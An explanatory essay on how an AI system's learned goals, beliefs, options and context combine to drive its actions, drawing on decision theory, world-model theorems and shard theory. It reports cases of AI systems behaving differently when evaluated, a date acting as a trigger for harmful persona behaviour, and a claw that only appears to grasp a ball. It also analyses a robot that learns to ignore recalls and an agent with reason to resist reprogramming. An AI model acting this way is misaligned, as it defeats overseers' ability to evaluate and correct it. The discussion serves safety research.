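# How learned goals combine with environmental context to produce an AI system's actions

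## Goals, beliefs, options and context

A trained AI system's actions depend on the goals it learned in training, its beliefs about its situation, and the options its surroundings give it. AI safety researchers study how these combine because they usually observe a system in one setting and have to predict what it will do in another. This is hard because a system can act quite differently when its surroundings change, even if its parameters stay the same. The difference may come from its goals, beliefs or options, and these causes can be hard to tell apart from its behavior alone.

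Two experiments on large language models (networks that learn to predict text) show how odd the changes can be. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model named Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model then did add type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. They also cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second *Terminator* film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

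The type-hint case can be described equally well as a change in belief, where the model came to treat the conversation as a test, or as a goal of writing tidy code that the model pursues only in tests. The 1984 case is stranger, because a date is just information, yet the behaviour that followed seems to reflect a different set of aims.

### What the words mean

People in this field use "goal" for at least three things. The *intended goal* is what the developers wanted the system to pursue. The *training objective* is the score that shaped its behaviour, either a reward that training pushes up or a loss that training pushes down. The *learned goal* is whatever the trained system acts to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it.

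*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment that shows how the intended goal, the training objective and the learned goal can differ. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to grab a ball with a claw, and human supervisors rewarded it based on what they saw through a camera. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The intended goal was to grasp the ball, and the training objective was the supervisors' approval. The learned goal, if the system had one at all, was closer to appearing to grasp the ball.

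The objective can also differ from the intended one even when every supervisor can see clearly what is happening. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means, so the reward includes people's beliefs about how to get what they want. For example, a designer might give a delivery robot a small reward for a full battery because she thinks full batteries lead to more deliveries.

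A *policy* is the rule, learned or designed, that maps a system's observations to its actions or to their probabilities. Every trained system has one, but people disagree about whether such systems also have goals in some further sense.

A *belief* is what the system treats as true or probable about its situation, including the effects of its own actions. Beliefs derive from a *world model*, an internal or implied account of how the system's environment works. Neither has to involve consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which examines whether AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of both, which mention only dispositions to act. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in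 ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so inferring a desire from an action requires assuming something about beliefs, and vice versa.

An *option*, or affordance, is an action that the environment makes possible for this system, given its abilities and tools. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance". In *What can I do here?* (2020), Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues develop a theory of affordances for reinforcement learning and note that learning algorithms usually assume every action is always available. That is a poor assumption for a robot with both hands full, which cannot grasp anything else until it puts something down. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists three properties of an affordance, drawn from earlier work: it depends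 on the agent's capabilities, it exists whether or not the agent perceives it, and it stays the same when the agent's needs or goals change. The second property distinguishes options from beliefs, and the third distinguishes them from goals.

A language model's options depend heavily on the software around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The same model has more options when engineers connect it to the web.

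Finally, *context* is everything about the present situation that can affect the action: observations, instructions, history, tools and surroundings. It is the broadest of these terms, and a piece of context may affect the action through a belief, an option or, on some accounts, the goal itself.

### How training shapes a policy

No one writes a goal into a system during reinforcement learning or language-model training. Bengio and colleagues describe deep learning as a method by which a network learns from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Data pass through layers of simple units, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards, and the algorithm changes the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely in similar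 situations. A language model begins with pre-training, in which the algorithm adjusts it to better predict how text continues, using a vast collection of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected examples and rewards for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, for answers that prove correct. Someone can state a goal in the instructions that the finished model receives, but those instructions are context, and what the model does with them depends on its policy. According to Ngo and colleagues, the algorithm selects for low training loss and for whatever its built-in biases favour, such as simple goals, and an undesirable goal can meet both conditions.

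### The expected-utility rule and a delivery robot

Decision theory offers a standard way to put goals, beliefs and options into one formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act will lead to that outcome:

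$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ measures how well outcome $o$ meets the system's goal, $P(o \mid a)$ is how likely the system believes action $a$ is to produce $o$, and $a$ ranges over the system's options. The rule selects the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery robot values a delivery at 10 and can take one of two routes or stay in the depot. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and uses time and energy worth 2, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Route B succeeds with probability 0.5 and uses time and energy worth 1, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Staying in the depot has a value of 0. The robot takes Route A because it has the highest expected value, but a change in its goals, beliefs or options could make it take Route B.

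| Situation | Value of delivery | Believed chance of success on A | Net for A | Net for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 4 | A |
| New belief about A | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Route A closed | 10 | no longer relevant | unavailable | 4 | B |
| Delivery matters less | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.20 | B |

The change of belief might come from a report of roadworks. With delivery still worth 10, the robot switches once it puts A's chance of success below 0.6, even if the report is false and the road is clear. A closure, by contrast, removes the action whatever the robot believes, so a robot that didn't know about the closure would set off along A and meet the barrier. A change of goal makes the robot switch only if it lowers the value of delivery to between 2 and 2.5. Below 2.5, the better odds on A no longer outweigh its extra cost, and below 2 the robot does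 not leave the depot.

An observer at the depot gate sees the same change each time. The robot used to turn towards A and now turns towards B.

Watching the robots for longer helps, up to a point. If route B carries a toll of 0.5, the robot for which delivery matters less returns to A (0.16 against −0.30), while the misinformed robot stays on B. But another robot might keep its old belief about A and acquire an aversion to that route worth 5 units. It would value A at 0.9 × 10 − 2 − 5 = 2, the same as the misinformed robot does, so no toll on B could distinguish the two. Raising the parcel's value to 20 would distinguish them, because the averse robot would return to A (11 against 9) and the misinformed one would stay on B (6 against 9). The observer therefore needs the right experiment as well as more data, and proofs show that even then behaviour can leave the goal undetermined.

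The inference gets worse when the robot's beliefs are wrong. The misinformed robot looks careless about parcels to an observer who knows the true state of the roads, because it passes up a route that works nine times in ten, but it is doing as well as it can given its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses goal-directed behaviour in language models relative to the agent's internal beliefs as well as to the truth. It also cites work from 2025 that proves limits on what anyone can learn about an agent's goals when the agent's world model differs from its environment.

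Some systems store the parts of the formula separately. Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues built in 2018. PlaNet estimates the current state $s_t$ from its past observations and actions, then generates many candidate action sequences, which are its options. A learned transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts where each sequence would lead, and a learned reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, estimates the reward along the predicted path. PlaNet uses these estimates to refine its plan, then acts on the result. An engineer could in principle replace only the transition model, which would amount to changing the beliefs and keeping the goal.

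More accurate beliefs do not correct a wrong goal in such a system. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model lets the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This can worsen goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal once conditions differ from training.

Most language models have no such labelled parts. A single network produces their behaviour, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such a network plans implicitly.

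Even with the formula, the line between goal and belief depends partly on how the system is described. Suppose a dispatcher marks a parcel "not urgent" and the robot lowers the parcel's value from 10 to 2.4. One can say that the robot now cares less about delivery, or that it has always cared about serving the dispatcher's priorities and the note has only changed its belief about what they are. Both descriptions give the same numbers for this trip.

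### Four views of how the pieces fit together

The view closest to the formula is that a capable system has one stable goal and pursues it by different means as its beliefs and options change. This resembles what Ngo and colleagues call planning towards internally represented goals, though their definition allows for several goals at once. On this view, the robot switched because of a new belief or a closed road, and the dispatcher's note was information about how to achieve the same goal.

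Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed shard theory for human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the theory replaces the single goal with many learned influences on decisions, called shards. Past reinforcement forms these shards, and particular contexts activate them. A shard theorist would ask what was different about the scene at the gate. Perhaps wet paving on route A activated a learned aversion to skidding, which outweighed the influence that favours quick delivery.

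According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pre-training. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, but the context at run time still affects which version of the Assistant appears. If a language model steered the robot, a proponent of this view would ask which character its instructions and history had brought out, since a conscientious courier would take A and a penny-pinching one might take B.

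The last view holds that a goal is only the description that best predicts behaviour. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and in 2024 researchers turned it into a formal measure of how well a proposed utility function predicts what an agent does. People who hold this view would choose between "cares less about delivery" and "distrusts route A" by checking which better predicts the robot's next hundred trips. If both predicted the trips equally well, they would say there was no further fact about which is correct.

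Any of these views can explain a single turn from A to B, but they differ on what causes it. On the stable-goal view, behaviour has a goal behind it that an observer may fail to discover, whereas on the predictive view there is almost nothing further to discover. If the environment changes, the stable-goal view predicts that the agent will pursue the old goal by new means, while shard theory predicts that a different mixture of influences will guide its actions. The views also differ on whether training history predicts the learned goal. Shard theory ties values to particular reinforcement events, while the persona selection model traces much of the Assistant to characters in the text the network was trained on before it received any reward.

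The dispatcher's note raises the question of whether context changes a system's goal, its beliefs or its options. Researchers can also ask whether goals exist inside the network, as a representation of a favoured outcome, a collection of shards or a character, though the predictive view requires none of these.

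## One stable goal, with beliefs and options explaining the variation

The idea that an agent can keep one goal while its actions vary is much older than AI. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (a want, a value, a felt duty) towards some kind of action, and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. A woman walks to the station because she wants to be in Leeds by noon and believes the 10.15 train will get her there. If she hears that the train is cancelled, she still wants to be in Leeds, but she walks to the coach stop instead.

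Davidson held that the belief and the desire make sense of the action and also cause it. The causal claim matters because people can have a good reason for an action but do it for a different one. A courier may want exercise and believe that cycling provides it, yet cycle today only because his van has broken down. His wish for exercise would make sense of the ride, but it did not cause it. Applying Davidson's account to an AI system therefore means claiming that a belief and a goal cause its actions, which is stronger than saying that they fit those actions.

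David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that belief alone does not move anyone to act. On this view, news of ice makes a driver slow down only because she already wants to avoid a crash. Some philosophers disagree, including Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1970 that recognising a future need can motivate a person without a separate desire. The Humean claim is true by construction for a planner like PlaNet, because its transition model predicts where each plan leads, but PlaNet cannot rank the plans until its reward model scores the results. For a network without separate parts for prediction and reward, the claim is empirical. If the claim holds, new information can redirect the system only through a goal it already has.

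### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that makes this picture precise. His agent ranks acts, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. For example, the act "take route A" leads to a delivery if the road is clear and to a wasted trip if it is blocked. Savage assumed that the agent can compare any two acts, including fanciful ones, and that its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. He also assumed the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts differ only in what happens when it rains, the agent's preference between them cannot depend on the outcomes they share when it is dry. Among other conditions, he required that an outcome be worth the same in every state.

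Given these assumptions, there is exactly one probability distribution $P$ over states, and a utility function $U$ that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[U(g)].$$

So a single utility function $U$ and a single probability function $P$ account for every choice. Bayesians add that evidence should change $P$ but not $U$, which is the stable-goal view.

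Separating beliefs cleanly from goals depends on assuming that outcomes keep their value across states. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.4. An observer could instead say that the probability is 0.2, that outcomes in rain are worth twice as much, and that outcomes in dry weather are worth three quarters as much. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so both descriptions rank all acts identically. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem, which is that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all actions, whereas a trained system's policy reveals only the most preferred ones.

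### Decision processes

Savage's agent makes a single choice, but most AI agents act repeatedly and change their surroundings as they go. Researchers usually model this with a Markov decision process, which Khetarpal and colleagues write as $\langle S, A, r, P, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and it depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

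$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. An optimal policy makes this value as large as possible from every state. An engineer can change $P$ or $A$, keep $r$ fixed, and get a completely different optimal policy. (On the stable-goal view a trained system acts as if it were maximising some $r$, though not necessarily its training reward.)

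An agent in a Markov decision process sees the true state, which real agents seldom do. In the partially observed version, which Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, sets out, a transition rule $T$ governs hidden states $x$, and the agent receives only observations $o$, with probabilities $Z(o \mid x)$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) draws the consequence that competent behaviour needs an internal belief over the possible states and a way to update it. The standard update, after taking action $a$ and observing $o$, is

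$$b'(x') \propto Z(o \mid x') \sum_x T(x' \mid x,a)\, b(x).$$

Suppose the delivery robot's route A fails only when roadworks block it, which happens on one day in ten. A traffic service reports roadworks on 90% of the days when the road is blocked and, by mistake, on 10% of the days when it is clear. After a report, the weight on "clear" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the weight on "blocked" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the robot should give each a probability of 0.5. Route A is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the robot takes B, which is worth 4. Two such robots at the same gate, seeing the same empty road, could take different routes because only one of them had received the report an hour earlier.

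Two agents with the same goal can act differently in a new situation because their beliefs differ, even if those beliefs agree about everything the agents have seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome score, which also depends on blood pressure. They construct two internal models that predict exactly the same results for both treatments in the original patients. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. For these patients, the first model gives the two treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, while the second model gives them 0.8 and 0.4. An AI with the first model would therefore pick the second treatment, and an AI with the second model would pick the first, though both are trying to maximise the same score.

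A belief can also change a policy without changing the goal as the designer sees it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that uses a station's measurements to answer questions about the weather. It learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its utility depends on being right about the weather, it should stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

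### A diagram of the robot's decision

Causal influence diagrams show which parts of such a situation affect which others. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, and arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. The delivery robot's diagram has six nodes.

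| Node | Shape | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Road condition | circle | nothing |
| Roadworks report | circle | road condition |
| Robot's choice | square | roadworks report |
| Battery charge | circle | robot's choice |
| Delivery | circle | robot's choice, road condition, battery charge |
| Utility | diamond | delivery, robot's choice |

No arrow runs from the road condition to the robot's choice, so the robot has to rely on the report. The arrow from the choice to the utility represents how much each route lowers the utility.

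The three ways of changing the robot's behaviour now have different places in the drawing, and each can be used while everything else stays the same. Falsifying the report changes the robot's beliefs, closing a route removes an option from the square, and rewriting the function inside the diamond changes the goal.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to work out what an optimal agent will react to. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. The road condition can have one because it affects the report, which helps the robot choose. The parcel's colour cannot have one, even if the robot has a camera, because knowing the colour would not help the robot choose. A designer may want a shutdown button to have a response incentive.

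### What the surroundings make possible

James Gibson developed his idea of affordances most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular animal, so it depends on both. For example, a fish can swim in water, but most land animals cannot. The idea fits the stable-goal view because it explains differences in action without relying on differences in goals.

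Khetarpal and colleagues needed a definition that a learning algorithm could use. They begin with the *intent* of an action, $I_a(s)$, which is the distribution of next states that action $a$ should produce from state $s$. The state affords the action if the actual result is close enough to the intended one:

$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The distance $d$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The agent's affordances are the state-action pairs that pass this test. In a grid of cells, "move left" passes everywhere except beside the left wall. If a lift takes the delivery robot to the upper floor four times in five, its distance from a perfect lift is 0.2, so using the lift counts as an affordance with a tolerance of 0.25 but not with 0.1.

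The definition does not depend on whether the result is worth having. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent that should go to sleep soon and may get a negative reward for drinking it.

An agent can also be wrong about its options. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that had to stack three blocks. They gave its planner a perfect simulator of the world and varied the accuracy of its information about which actions were available. When the search budget was limited, wrong information about the available actions led to catastrophic failures despite the perfect simulator.

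In a second experiment, the arm tried to move three blocks close together while a language model predicted the results of its actions. When the planner considered every action, the arm never completed the task within ten steps. When a language model first listed the actions that seemed possible, the arm needed five steps on average, and with a correct list it needed two. These averages come from only four random seeds, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The reward was the same throughout, yet someone watching the first version might easily have concluded that the arm wasn't trying to move the blocks together.

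### New options and instrumental goals

Suppose the city opens a towpath to delivery robots. The robot believes this route has a 0.95 probability of success and a cost of 1.5, so the route's net value is 0.95 × 10 − 1.5 = 8. The robot takes the towpath instead of A, which is still worth 7. Its goal and its beliefs about the old routes have not changed.

If the robot's utilities and beliefs stay the same, opening the towpath can make it choose the towpath, but cannot make it switch from A to B. If it does start taking B, either it must have learned something from the opening (perhaps that the city plans to dig up A), or it is not maximising a fixed utility function.

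Often the best new option is a step towards something else. On a cold morning, a weak battery cuts the chance of success to 0.5 on A and 0.3 on B, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. If the depot has a charger that restores the usual chances at a cost of 0.5, the robot's best plan is to charge and then take A, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 − 0.5 = 6.5. Charging has become an instrumental goal, although the utility function doesn't include the battery.

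An instrumental goal should disappear when it stops being useful. If a mechanic fits a battery that copes with the cold, a robot that charged only to make deliveries will stop doing so. A robot that keeps charging may have come to value a full battery for its own sake, which is a real possibility if its designer rewarded full batteries during training.

Everitt and colleagues give a simple test for where instrumental goals can arise. A diagram allows what they call an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. Battery charge lies on such a path in the robot's diagram. In their own example, a system chooses posts for a user to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. They suggest removing the path by rewarding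 the system for clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The test requires a correct causal diagram, and it shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). For a small version of this problem, suppose half of the delivery robot's failures on route A happen because the dispatcher recalls it, and a software update lets it ignore recalls, which lowers its utility by 0.1. Ignoring recalls then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 2 − 0.1 = 7.4, compared with 7 for obeying them. The robot therefore starts ignoring recalls after the update, even though its utility function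 hasn't changed.

Omohundro's argument also gives a reason to expect goals to be stable. A robot that values deliveries would predict that it would make fewer of them if someone reprogrammed it to value tidiness. That is a bad result by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. But the argument applies only to an agent that already has a goal about the future, understands that someone might change that goal, and has some way to prevent it. It doesn't explain how a system would acquire a stable goal.

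### What competent agents must have learned

The case so far assumes that the agent has beliefs that can explain why its actions vary. Researchers have recently proved several theorems that derive something like beliefs from competence alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model predicts what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

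Their proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a tester tells the delivery robot that route A is clear with probability $q$, and gradually lowers $q$. A is worth $10q - 2$, and the robot switches to B when $q$ falls below 0.6. At that point both routes are worth 4. B is worth $10p - 1$, where $p$ is its chance of success, so the tester can work out that $p$ is 0.5 without sending anything along B. Richens and Everitt show that enough tests of this kind recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack weak causal links.

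They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. She cannot experiment on them. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with every mixture of "local" interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount, though it may be told which change has occurred. The tester must know the agent's utility function. The result holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the environment, with some finely balanced exceptions. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. This excludes every case with an instrumental goal in the sense above, including the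 robot's diagram, where the choice affects the battery and the battery affects the delivery. They expect that the proof can work without this last assumption, and that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal less complete models.

Richens and colleagues turned in 2025 to agents that do change their surroundings. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent receives a goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, and it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. If it can do this for all sequences up to length $n$, its policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with error at most

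$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.9 and the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 when $n$ is 10 and about 0.045 when $n$ is 100.

This estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals that work like bets. The robot's goal might be either to press a left button and then succeed on at most $k$ of its next hundred trips along A, or to press a right button and then succeed on more than $k$. If A works nine times in ten, a competent robot presses right when $k$ is well below 90 and left when it is well above. The value of $k$ at which the robot switches buttons shows the success rate its policy implies for A.

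The theorem requires a finite environment whose rules do not change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can see the true state. It also requires planning over more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error that shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

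Two papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions, though both still assume a finite environment whose rules do not change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Such agents therefore cannot avoid learning about their environment by randomising. Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average. If one bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible chooses the wrong bet about 5.6% of the time. Nayebi also shows that when states are hidden, such an agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets, which is close to saying that it must have beliefs. The proof covers only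 differences that the tests reveal, so the agent may still treat two hidden worlds as the same if they produce the same observations on every test.

An agent trained on one goal may encode much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for any non-constant reward contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full model would need a separate probability distribution for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

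These results strengthen the stable-goal view's claim about beliefs. A system that does well across many environments, or at many long tasks, has something that plays the role of beliefs, whatever its architecture. The results give less support to the claim that the system has a stable goal, because Richens and colleagues' proof takes the goal as an input. The proof infers a world model from a policy and a goal, whereas planning algorithms produce a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues also make clear that the policy contains the world model as information, and that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses it to plan.

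### Does coherent behaviour imply a stable goal?

The traditional argument for attributing a utility function to capable agents is that agents without one can be exploited. Suppose a robot prefers route A to B, B to C and C to A, and will give up a little energy for each swap. Someone can keep offering it the route it prefers to its current one until its battery is flat. According to this argument, a very capable agent would avoid such losses, and to do so it must have preferences that a utility function can represent.

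Critics reply that a utility function is too easy to find. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that if outcomes can be entire histories, any policy maximises some utility function, for example one that gives 1 to the histories the policy produces and 0 to all others. Richens and colleagues similarly observe that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts purely at random. A utility function is informative about an agent only when it covers a limited set of outcomes, such as deliveries and energy used, and the coherence argument does not determine which set to use.

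The argument also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid exploitation without this ability. A robot might have no preference between a hospital parcel and a school parcel, and no preference between the school parcel and a slightly damaged hospital parcel. Someone could try to get it to trade the good hospital parcel for the school parcel, and then the school parcel for the damaged one. The robot can avoid this trick by never accepting something worse than what it has already given up, even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

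Richens and colleagues, citing work from 2024, state that most current AI systems do not satisfy Savage's axioms. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding may no longer hold for the best of them.

The best reply on behalf of the stable-goal view is that incoherence usually lowers reward, even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent, and training changes the weights in ways that increase reward. A robot that goes back and forth between two routes wastes energy and delivers late, so training will tend to remove the habit. The world-model theorems make part of this argument precise. If a robot acts as though B works half the time in one test and four fifths of the time in another, with the same information in both, it is wrong in at least one of them. The error will lower its score on a demanding enough set of tests, so an agent that does well on all of them has to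 act on roughly consistent estimates. Nayebi, like Richens and colleagues, derives this from performance, without assuming that the agent is rational.

This reply is convincing about beliefs and about waste that lowers the training score, but weaker on whether there is a single goal. Training does not select against an inconsistency that does not lower the training score, and an agent can be coherent in every situation training covers while what it would pursue elsewhere remains undetermined. The agents in the 2025 theorem are particularly hard to explain with a single goal, because they are extremely competent and pursue whichever goal someone gives them. A defender can say that they have the stable goal of carrying out instructions and that each instruction is information about how to do so. That is a reasonable description of an assistant, but the goal is so general that predicting what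 the assistant will do depends mostly on knowing the instruction.

The stable-goal view still makes a testable prediction. If beliefs and options account for all the variation, an agent should make the same trade-offs whenever its beliefs and options are the same. Suppose a robot spends up to three units of energy to secure an extra delivery when it starts from the depot's blue bay, but only one when it starts from the green bay, with the same roads, reports and battery. No single utility function over deliveries and energy describes that robot, even if it performs well from both bays.

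## Many learned values, with context deciding which of them act

In shard theory, the robot that makes different trade-offs in its two bays is an ordinary product of training, though its behavior is hard to reconcile with the stable-goal view. Pope and Turner developed the theory for human values and expect it to apply to AI systems too. They call any learned, context-dependent influence on decisions a "value", so both a weakness for doughnuts and a commitment to honesty count. A shard is a group of such influences produced by similar rewards.

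The theory assumes that most of the brain's fine wiring starts out random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compared these two kinds of learning to a language model's pre-training and post-training, and said most of the ability in both cases comes from prediction. The context that activates a shard is whatever information reaches its part of the network, including beliefs and memories as well as present sights.

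### From a sip of juice to a value

Pope and Turner explain the process using the example of a baby and a pouch of apple juice. The details are speculative, but they illustrate the theory's account of each stage.

The baby is born with a simple circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. When she happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it, the circuit fires, and learning strengthens the computations that led to the sip. At first these are little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch in the middle of her view. She does nothing about juice behind her, because she cannot yet represent things that are out of sight.

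Meanwhile she is learning to predict her surroundings, and eventually she can represent the juice as being behind her. One day she happens to turn around and see the pouch, and her existing reflex makes her grab it. This time the reward strengthens turning as well as grabbing in situations where she represents juice as being behind her. Later it also strengthens crude planning, since working out which movement will bring a pouch into view leads to juice too.

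The computations that led the baby to sip were about pouches, so those grew stronger without the baby having to think about reward. A computation such as "do whatever sets off the sugar circuit" played no part in the sip, so it was not strengthened. Pope and Turner conclude that an adult who likes juice would refuse an electrode that stimulated the circuit directly, because she can foresee that she would drink less juice afterwards.

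In an artificial network, the corresponding step is easy to write down. Suppose the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient is the direction that makes $a$ more likely in $s$. The reward sets only the size and sign of the change, so the network need not represent it at all. The step also leaves alone any weight to which the probability of $a$ in $s$ was insensitive. But the weights that do change are in use in other situations too, and the equation doesn't say how far the new tendency will spread.

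Critics accept that a network need not end up pursuing reward, but doubt that this holds for systems trained on a very wide range of tasks. A liking for juice is a good stand-in for reward in a nursery, but few stand-ins keep earning high reward across thousands of different tasks, so training may favour a system that represents the reward and pursues it directly. One answer is that early values affect what a system later learns. Many people avoid cocaine because they know they would come to crave it, and a system that foresaw a similar change in itself might avoid the experiences that would cause it.

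### What the reward history should predict

If the theory is right, someone who knows which situations a system was rewarded in can predict which of its values will influence its actions in a new one. CHAI gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. The resulting friendship shard should have most influence in similar situations, and Turner reports that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them.

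Pope and Turner explain a puzzle about altruism in the same way. Most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. People learned to help children mostly from rewards they got when the child was in front of them, so knowing that a child is in danger activates the shard less strongly than seeing the child does.

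The theory also predicts that conflicting values can coexist in one network. A robot might have learned to value speed on hospital runs from the blue bay and thrift on routine runs from the green bay. An inspector who watched it only at the green bay would see no sign that it also valued speed until it changed bays.

Now suppose the depot opens a turquoise bay next to the green one. The robot might behave partly as it does in the blue bay if similarity depends on colour, but it should be thrifty if location matters more. Shard theory does not predict which, because it has no agreed measure of how similar two contexts are. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, an attempt to test the theory on a small network, acknowledges that "shard" has no rigorous definition. There is also no agreed way to count the shards in a network or measure their strength.

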